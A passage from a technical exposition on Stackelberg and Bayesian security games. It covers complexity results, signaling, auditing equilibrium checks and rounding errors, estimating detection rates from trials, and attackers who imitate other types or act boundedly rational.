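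The guard in the earlier example can follow only two schedules, one covering targets 1 and 2 and the other targets 2 and 3. In the test of the list (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the defender gets 2 for stopping an attack on any target. Choosing each schedule half the time guarantees a payoff of 1, so the list is achievable. In the test of (0.6, 0.5, 0.5), the defender gets 1.67, 2 and 2 for stopping attacks on targets 1, 2 and 3, and can guarantee only 0.91. No policy achieves this list, because targets 1 and 3 are on different schedules and would together need the guard 110% of the time.

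The equivalence covers all possible payoffs for a given collection of permitted sets, so a game with special payoffs can be easier. Xu gives the example of k guards at the junctions of a network in which every pair of junctions is linked, and each guard protects all the links at one junction. Finding the best junctions for arbitrary weights is NP-hard, but if every link is worth the same, placing the guards at random junctions is optimal.

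For Nash equilibria, Xu relies on a result by Korzhyk and colleagues that converts any security game with one attacker type into a zero-sum game. The conversion sets the defender's payoffs to the negative of the attacker's and adjusts the attack probabilities to compensate. Suppose stopping an attack is worth 6 to the defender on target 1 and 2 on target 2, while being stopped lowers the attacker's payoff by 2 on either target. If the attacker chooses each target half the time, guarding target 1 is worth three times as much to the defender as guarding target 2. In the zero-sum game, stopping an attack is worth 2 to the defender on either target, so the attacker has to choose target 1 three times as often as target 2, or 75% of the time, to keep that ratio. The attacker still uses the same targets, so the new probabilities are also a best response.

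Xu's results do not cover games with several attacker types. Converting such a game to a zero-sum game changes the attack probabilities, and therefore how often each type appears to attack. Dividing by the new total corrects this if there is only one type. With several types, setting up the zero-sum game requires their new shares, which depend on the game's solution. The exception is when the ratio between the defender's and the attacker's stakes is the same for all of a type's attacks. The new shares are then proportional to p_i · k_i, as in the reweighted detection game.

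### Sending signals to attackers

A leader who can send a separate message to each type may get a higher payoff and, surprisingly, have an easier problem to solve. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a large firm that can assign its only research team to product 1 or product 2. A start-up wants to enter the market for product 1 with probability 0.55 and the market for product 2 with probability 0.45. The firm does not know which when it assigns the team.

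A start-up interested in product 1 gains 2 if it enters without competition from the team and loses 1 if it faces competition. A start-up interested in product 2 gains 1 or loses 1 in the same circumstances. If the start-up stays out, it gets nothing and the firm gets 1. To deter entry, the firm must assign the team to product 1 at least two-thirds of the time if the start-up is interested in product 1, or to product 2 at least half the time if it is interested in product 2. The firm cannot do both, so without messages its best policy is to deter the more likely type, for an expected payoff of 0.55.

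Suppose instead that the firm learns the start-up's type after assigning the team and can then send a warning. It assigns the team to each product half the time. If the start-up is interested in product 1, the firm sends the warning whenever the team works on product 1, and half the time when it works on product 2. A start-up that receives the warning concludes that the team is on product 1 with probability 2/3, which is just enough to keep it out. This happens 75% of the time. A start-up interested in product 2 gets no information and always stays out. The firm's expected payoff rises to 0.55 · 0.75 + 0.45 = 0.8625. (Xu and colleagues print 0.875, which would be correct if both types were equally likely.)

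The leader can compute the best strategy and messages with one linear program, whose size is polynomial in the numbers of actions and types. Each message recommends an action to the follower. For each type, the unknowns are the joint probabilities that the leader takes action i and recommends action j. Two sets of linear constraints ensure that the leader's action has the same probabilities for every type and that following the recommendation is always a best response.

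Without messages, the follower's action cannot depend on what the leader actually did. Each joint probability must then equal the leader's probability of i times the follower's probability of j, which brings back the product of unknowns. With messages, the joint probabilities don't have to take this form.

A linear program also suffices if the leader cannot observe the type and has to ask for it, as long as the program includes constraints that make it worthwhile to answer honestly. Xu and colleagues give such a scheme for the example, and it earns the firm about 0.78.

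Messages do not help in a zero-sum game, because any information the leader gives away can only benefit the follower. They also do not help if every type receives the same message.

In security games, the problem is usually still hard. The linear program has variables for every defender action, and k guards can protect n targets in very many ways. Xu and colleagues proved that finding the best combination of guards and messages is NP-hard even if each attacker type is interested in at most four targets and the defender's payoffs do not depend on the type.

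One special case, modelled on fare evasion, can be solved in polynomial time. Each type of passenger is interested only in its own station and in buying a ticket, and buying a ticket gives both sides a fixed payoff. The inspectors can send different messages at different stations, so they don't need to ask passengers for their type. If both options are ordinary targets instead, a subproblem that the natural algorithm relies on is already NP-hard.

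### Conitzer's open problem

The hardness proof for many types concerns Stackelberg strategies. In a 2026 note that he first prepared for a research programme in 2015, Conitzer asks whether a Bayes-Nash equilibrium is also hard to compute in such games. In his game, the defender has r identical guards and chooses r targets to protect. An attacker of one of several types then chooses a target without seeing the defender's choice. The input lists all targets, types and payoffs.

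This game differs from the detection game in two main ways:

- **Limited resources.** The coverage probabilities must add up to r, whereas the detection game sets no limit on how much the defender can flag.
- **Unrelated payoffs.** Each player prefers the obvious outcome (the defender wants an attacked target to be guarded, and the attacker wants it unguarded), but the sizes of their gains and losses need not match. In the detection game, the defender loses what the attacker gains.

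The difficulty comes from the unrelated payoffs, because the game cannot be converted into a zero-sum game without already knowing the types' adjusted shares. The limit on guards would not be a problem by itself. If the payoffs were opposed, the defender could add the constraint Σ_v π(v) = r to the linear program and still read the attackers' response from the multipliers.

Ordinary two-player games without types show the opposite pattern when the input lists every strategy. The leader can find a Stackelberg strategy in polynomial time by solving one linear program per follower action. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as a large class of problems that always have a solution but no known polynomial-time method of finding it.

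Li and colleagues' algorithm computes the equilibrium quickly in practice. It starts with no guards and lets every type attack its favourite target. It then gradually increases the number of guards in fractional amounts, adjusting both sides' strategies to keep them in equilibrium.

The adjustment is complicated when types share targets. In the running example, the detection losses at a and b are 4 and 8 for type 1, and 4 and 10 for type 2. If both types are indifferent between a and b, coverage of a must rise twice as fast as coverage of b to keep type 1 indifferent, but 2.5 times as fast to keep type 2 indifferent. The algorithm first moves each type's attacks between the targets, without changing the total on either one, until the required rates no longer conflict. It does this by solving a minimum-cost flow problem in which the costs are logarithms of the detection losses.

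Each round takes polynomial time, and random test games needed only a few rounds. However, Li and colleagues proved only an exponential upper bound on the number of rounds, though they found no family of games that needs more than polynomially many. They also showed that computing an equilibrium is at least as hard as a standard minimum-cost matching problem, so a linear-time algorithm is unlikely. Their results don't rule out a polynomial-time algorithm.

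### Complexity of the main cases

The table assumes that the input lists all the attacks. If it does not, the attacker's best response can itself be NP-hard.

| Payoffs and attacker types | What the defender computes | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Detection game; the defender loses a fixed multiple of each type's gain | Min-max policy and Bayes-Nash equilibrium | Polynomial, with one linear program |
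| Unrelated payoffs, one type | Stackelberg policy | Polynomial, with one linear program per attack |
| Unrelated payoffs, fixed number of types m | Stackelberg policy | Polynomial, with up to \|V\|^m linear programs |
| Unrelated payoffs, any number of types | Stackelberg policy | Strongly NP-hard; DOBSS takes exponential time in the worst case |
| Security game with one type and a fixed collection of permitted guard assignments | Stackelberg strategy, or the best or worst Nash equilibrium | Polynomial exactly if the defender's best response is |
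| Any number of types, separate messages to each, all leader actions listed | Stackelberg strategy with messages | Polynomial, with one linear program |
| Security game with any number of types and separate messages to each | Stackelberg strategy with messages | NP-hard, apart from special cases such as fare evasion |
| Security game with any number of types, identical guards and unrelated payoffs | Bayes-Nash equilibrium | Posed as an open problem by Conitzer |

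## Checking the answer and finding what went wrong

An auditor can check a policy and a claimed equilibrium response with one scan of the payoffs and a few sums, without solving a linear program. The auditor should start from the original payoffs rather than the solver's figures, because a mistake in setting up the program also affects its output.

### Four checks

1. Each type's probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. If they add up to p_i instead, someone has probably copied the multipliers from the defender's program and forgotten to divide by p_i.
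2. No type puts any probability on an attack that pays it less than G_i.
3. The balance condition holds for every attack.
4. The defender's and the attackers' objective values agree.

The defender's value is the worst-case cost of the policy, Σ_i p_i · G_i + Σ_v w(v) · π(v). The attackers' value is the lowest cost that any policy could achieve against their response. To calculate it, let

g(v) = Σ_i p_i · α_v^i · D_i(v) − w(v)

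be the defender's net gain from flagging v. As in the dual program, the lowest cost is Σ_i Σ_v p_i · α_v^i · U_i^u(v) minus the sum of all positive g(v). In the example, both values are 86/15.

In exact arithmetic, the second and third checks together imply the fourth, and the reverse is also true. The fourth is still worth doing, because it turns small violations into a single amount in the same units as the payoffs. The difference between the two values is

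Σ_i p_i · Σ_v α_v^i · (G_i − r_i(v)) + Σ_v s(v),

where s(v) is (1 − π(v)) · g(v) if g(v) is positive and −π(v) · g(v) otherwise. The first sum is what the attackers miss by not playing best responses. The second is what the defender could save by changing the policy while the attackers' response stays the same.

| Policy | Response | Attackers miss | Defender misses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
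| (0, 0.6, 2/3) | Equilibrium response | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0.6, 2/3) | Type 1 plays c 60% of the time, type 2 plays b 40%, otherwise both play a | 0 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| (0, 0.5, 2/3) | Equilibrium response to (0, 0.6, 2/3) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

If the gap between the two objective values is 0.1, the defender cannot gain more than 0.1 per attack by changing the policy alone, and type i cannot gain more than 0.1/p_i by changing its attacks. The policy's worst-case loss is also at most 0.1 above the minimum possible, because that minimum always lies between the two values.

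A large gap does not prove that the policy is bad. In the second row, the policy is min-max, and the whole gap of 1.73 comes from the response. To judge the policy alone, the auditor has to find the response with the smallest gap. That gap equals the amount by which the policy's worst-case cost exceeds the minimum.

### A rounding error that leaves no solution

If someone stores π(c) as 0.667 instead of 2/3, type 1's payoff from c falls to 1.996 and, as noted earlier, a strict comparison with G_1 = 2 excludes c. In the linear program for an equilibrium response, α_c^1 is then zero. Type 2 does not use c either. The balance condition for c,

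0.5 · 12 · α_c^1 + 0.5 · 6 · α_c^2 = 2,

becomes 0 = 2, and the solver reports that the program is infeasible.

Rounding down to 0.666 does not help, because attack c then gives type 1 a payoff of 2.008 and becomes its only best attack. Type 1 must therefore always play c, and the balance condition becomes 6 = 2, which is false.

Errors near zero cause a similar problem. If a solver returns π(a) = 0.000001 instead of 0, the program treats a as an attack that the defender sometimes flags. The gain from detecting a must then equal 14 instead of being at most 14, but it cannot exceed 4 even if everyone plays a.

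None of these errors matters much to the defender. Storing 0.667 instead of 2/3 raises the worst-case loss by 2 · (0.667 − 2/3), or about 0.0007 per attack. The program fails because it requires exact ties, and a tiny change in a probability can break a tie.

### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to add a tolerance δ, so that the program forbids an attack only if its payoff is more than δ below G_i. Rounding to three decimals changes each probability by at most 0.0005, so it changes any of type 1's payoffs by at most 0.0005 · 12 = 0.006. The computed payoffs of two attacks that tie exactly can therefore differ by at most 0.012. With δ = 0.012, the program keeps c and returns the correct response. The program also needs a small tolerance when it decides whether π(v) counts as 0 or 1.

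Too large a tolerance admits attacks that are clearly worse. With δ = 1, type 1 may also use b, and the solver could return a response in which type 1 plays b two-thirds of the time and loses about 0.53 per attack.

Exact fractions remove the need for a tolerance if the input is exact. They do not help if the stored policy contains a rounded value such as 667/1000, because that policy is not exactly min-max, although the difference is negligible.

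Another approach is to allow violations of the balance conditions and minimise their total. This always gives an answer, but the total can be misleading. With π(c) = 0.667 and the strict rule for ties, the smallest total violation is 2, all of it at c, while with π(b) = 0.5, which is a real mistake, it is only 1. Minimising the gap is better because the gap measures every violation by its effect on payoffs. This is still a linear program, and it doesn't have to enforce strict ties, because an attack below G_i is allowed but adds to the gap.

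Using the dual variables of the defender's own program also avoids having to decide how to handle ties, but those variables correspond to a newly computed policy. The auditor still has to calculate the gap between the response they give and the policy in use.

| Remedy | Result for π(c) = 0.667 | Result for π(b) = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of 0.012 | Correct response | Infeasible |
| Exact fractions | Infeasible, unless someone restores 2/3 | Infeasible |
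| Smallest total violation, strict ties | 2 | 1 |
| Smallest gap | 0.0007 | 0.1 |
| Dual variables, then the gap | 0.0007 | 0.1 |

### Telling rounding from a bad policy

The program is also infeasible when the policy is truly not min-max, so the auditor needs to know how large an error rounding could cause. If every stored probability is within η of its value in a min-max policy, the worst-case cost exceeds the minimum by at most

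η · (Σ_i p_i · max_v D_i(v) + Σ_v w(v)).

The first part covers the attackers' extra gains, and the second covers the extra false alarms. In the example, the bracket is 11 + 20 = 31, so rounding to three decimals can add at most 0.0005 · 31 = 0.0155. Rounding can therefore explain the excess of 0.0007 for π(c) = 0.667, but not the excess of 0.1 for π(b) = 0.5.

If the method that produced the policy is still available, the auditor can also rerun it with more digits. Storing 0.6667 instead of 0.667 reduces the excess cost tenfold. But if a policy flags b half the time because of a faulty estimate of false alarms, its excess cost will stay at 0.1 however many digits are stored.

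Small errors in the payoff caps are not a serious problem either. The cost formula for caps never gives a value below the defender's loss, so caps that nearly minimise this value give a nearly min-max policy.

### Estimating the policy from trials

An outsider, whether an auditor or an attacker, may have to estimate the detection probabilities by submitting test samples and counting how many the defender flags. Suppose every estimate is within ε of the true π(v). Each estimated payoff is then within ε · D_i(v) of the true one. Let v* be type i's truly best attack and v' the attack that looks best on the estimates. At worst, the estimates make v* look worse by ε · D_i(v*) and v' look better by ε · D_i(v'). Since v' looks at least as good as v*, choosing it costs the type at most

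ε · (D_i(v*) + D_i(v')) ≤ 2ε · max_v D_i(v).

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives a value for ε. For n independent trials of one attack, the probability that the observed share of flags is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The union bound adds up these probabilities: the chance that at least one of |V| estimates is off by that much is at most 2|V| · e^(−2nε²). For 95% confidence, we set this equal to 0.05 and solve for ε:

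ε = √(ln(2|V|/0.05) / (2n)).

With three attacks and 1,000 trials of each, ε = √(ln 120 / 2,000) ≈ 0.049. Acting on the estimates then lowers type 1's expected payoff by at most 2 · 0.049 · 12 ≈ 1.17 per attack, and type 2's by at most 0.98.

These limits are large compared with the payoff of 2 that each type can get, but they cover every possible policy. Under the policy (0, 0.6, 2/3), errors of up to 0.049 don't reduce either type's payoff. Type 1's estimated payoff from attack b could be almost 1.6, but its estimated payoff from a would still be at least 1.8. Guaranteeing that type 1 loses at most 0.1 under any policy would take about 138,000 trials per attack. The number of attacks matters much less, since 1,000 trials of each still give ε ≈ 0.064 with 100 attacks instead of three.

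For an auditor, the same error of 0.049 leaves the policy's worst-case loss uncertain by up to 0.049 · 31 ≈ 1.5, so a thousand trials per attack are too few to guarantee that the auditor will notice a fault that raises that loss by 0.1.

The calculation requires independent trials. If the defender draws a threshold every morning and uses it all day, 1,000 identical samples on the same day reveal no more than one. The calculation also requires the policy to stay the same. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) describes a leader who exploits a follower that learns from experience. The leader first rewards one action so that its average payoff looks high, then switches to a strategy under which another action is better for the follower. A defender could do this by letting large payments through while thieves are testing the system.

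### Attackers who imitate another type

A defender may also have to learn about the attackers, who can exploit this. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies a defender who tries different strategies, observes the attacker's best responses and infers the attacker's payoffs from them. The attacker picks another type and consistently behaves as that type would, even after the learning is over, so the defender cannot tell the difference.

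In their example, one guard protects two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either. The attacker gains 3 from A and 1 from B, and nothing if the guard is there. Against an honest attacker, the defender guards A three-quarters of the time, which makes both targets equally attractive. The attacker gets 0.75 and the defender loses 0.25. If the attacker pretends that A is worth only 1, the defender guards each target half the time. The attacker can then attack A for an expected gain of 1.5, and the defender loses 0.5.

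The attacker makes the game look zero-sum by pretending that A is worth 1. Gan and colleagues prove that in security games of this kind, it is always optimal for the attacker to mislead the defender into playing the min-max strategy, which the defender could have computed without learning anything about the attacker. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) gives a polynomial-time method for finding the follower's best fake payoffs in all Stackelberg games, so the defender cannot count on the deception being too hard to compute.

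As a remedy, Gan and colleagues let the defender commit in advance to a strategy for each type the attacker might appear to be. In the example, the defender could guard B with probability 0.49 instead of 0.5. An attacker who pretends to value both targets equally must then attack B and gets only about 0.5, which is less than they would get by being honest. For a finite list of types, Gan and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm to find the plan that maximises the share of the honest-case payoff the defender keeps against the worst type.

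The tests used random games, for example with 50 targets, 10 guards and 100 attacker types. When all the types were random, ignoring imitation lowered the defender's payoff very little. When the list always included a type with payoffs exactly opposed to the defender's, ignoring imitation lowered the defender's payoff substantially, while the best plan sometimes achieved almost the full payoff of the honest case.

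Nguyen and Xu (2019), in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, prove that the attacker never gains from imitation in an exactly zero-sum security game. This result does not apply to the detection game, where false alarms add to the defender's losses and those losses also depend on the attacker's type.

Suppose every attacker in the running example is type 1, but the bank has to infer this from past attacks. If they are honest, the bank's policy is (0, 0.5, 2/3) and they get 2. If they imitate type 2 by playing a 27% of the time, b 40% and c 33%, the bank adopts the best policy against type 2 alone, (0, 0.6, 1/3). Their average payoff rises to about 3.0, mostly because they now get 6 from c. The bank's cost per attack rises from 5.33 to 6.08.

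All four checks succeed if the auditor uses type 2's payoffs, because the attack frequencies are what type 2 would choose in equilibrium. The bank's accounts are more informative, because a missed payment c costs the bank 10 if the thief is type 1 and 4 if the thief is type 2.

### Attackers who do not maximise their expected payoff

The min-max guarantee holds however attackers choose their attacks, even if they are careless or averse to risk. Under the policy (0, 0.6, 2/3), no attack gives either type more than 2 on average, so the defender's expected cost cannot exceed 5.73. The guarantee requires correct payoffs and type shares. The predicted response is less robust because it assumes that attackers use only attacks with the highest expected payoff.

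Qian and colleagues show that an attacker's risk aversion can matter greatly when the game is not zero-sum. In their example, a policy gives the attacker the same expected payoff at two targets, and the defender relies on the attacker choosing the one that is better for the defender. A risk-averse attacker instead chooses the other target, where the reward is smaller but likelier and the defender's loss can be arbitrarily large. The researchers also prove that in a zero-sum game, the defender can ignore the attacker's attitude to risk and play the min-max strategy.

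For attackers who make mistakes, researchers often use the quantal response model, in which better attacks are more likely but no attack has probability zero. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, in *Decoding the Imitation Security Game*, give the formula. In the notation used here, type i chooses v with probability

e^(λ · r_i(v)) / Σ_u e^(λ · r_i(u)).

With λ = 0 the attacker chooses completely at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches a best response. Once the payoffs are known from the scan, this formula is used instead of the linear program to predict attacks. With λ = 1, type 1 plays a and c 41% of the time each and b 18% of the time. Type 2 plays a and b 47% of the time each and c 6% of the time.

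These mistakes lower the defender's cost to about 5.60. But the balance conditions no longer hold, because detecting c gains 2.64 at a cost of 2, and detecting b gains 3.08 at a cost of 4. The policy is still safe, but a defender who was sure the attackers would keep making the same mistakes could do better by always flagging c and never flagging b.

Relying on an attacker's mistakes is risky because the attacker can fake them. In a two-target game from Nguyen and colleagues, an attacker who plays best responses gets 1 and the defender gets 10. If the attacker instead chooses targets at random and the defender adapts, the attacker gets 4.5 on average and the defender loses 9.5.

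Some attacks come from fixed scripts that do not respond to the policy. Roussillon and Loiseau note that the defender can include them by adjusting the false-alarm costs. Suppose there is one scripted attack for every ten strategic ones, scripted attacks always use c, and catching one saves the defender 12. The net cost of flagging c then falls from 2 to 2 − 0.1 · 12 = 0.8 per strategic attack. The policy in the example stays the same, but type 1 now plays c only 13% of the time instead of 33%, because catching scripted attacks already offsets much of the cost of flagging c.
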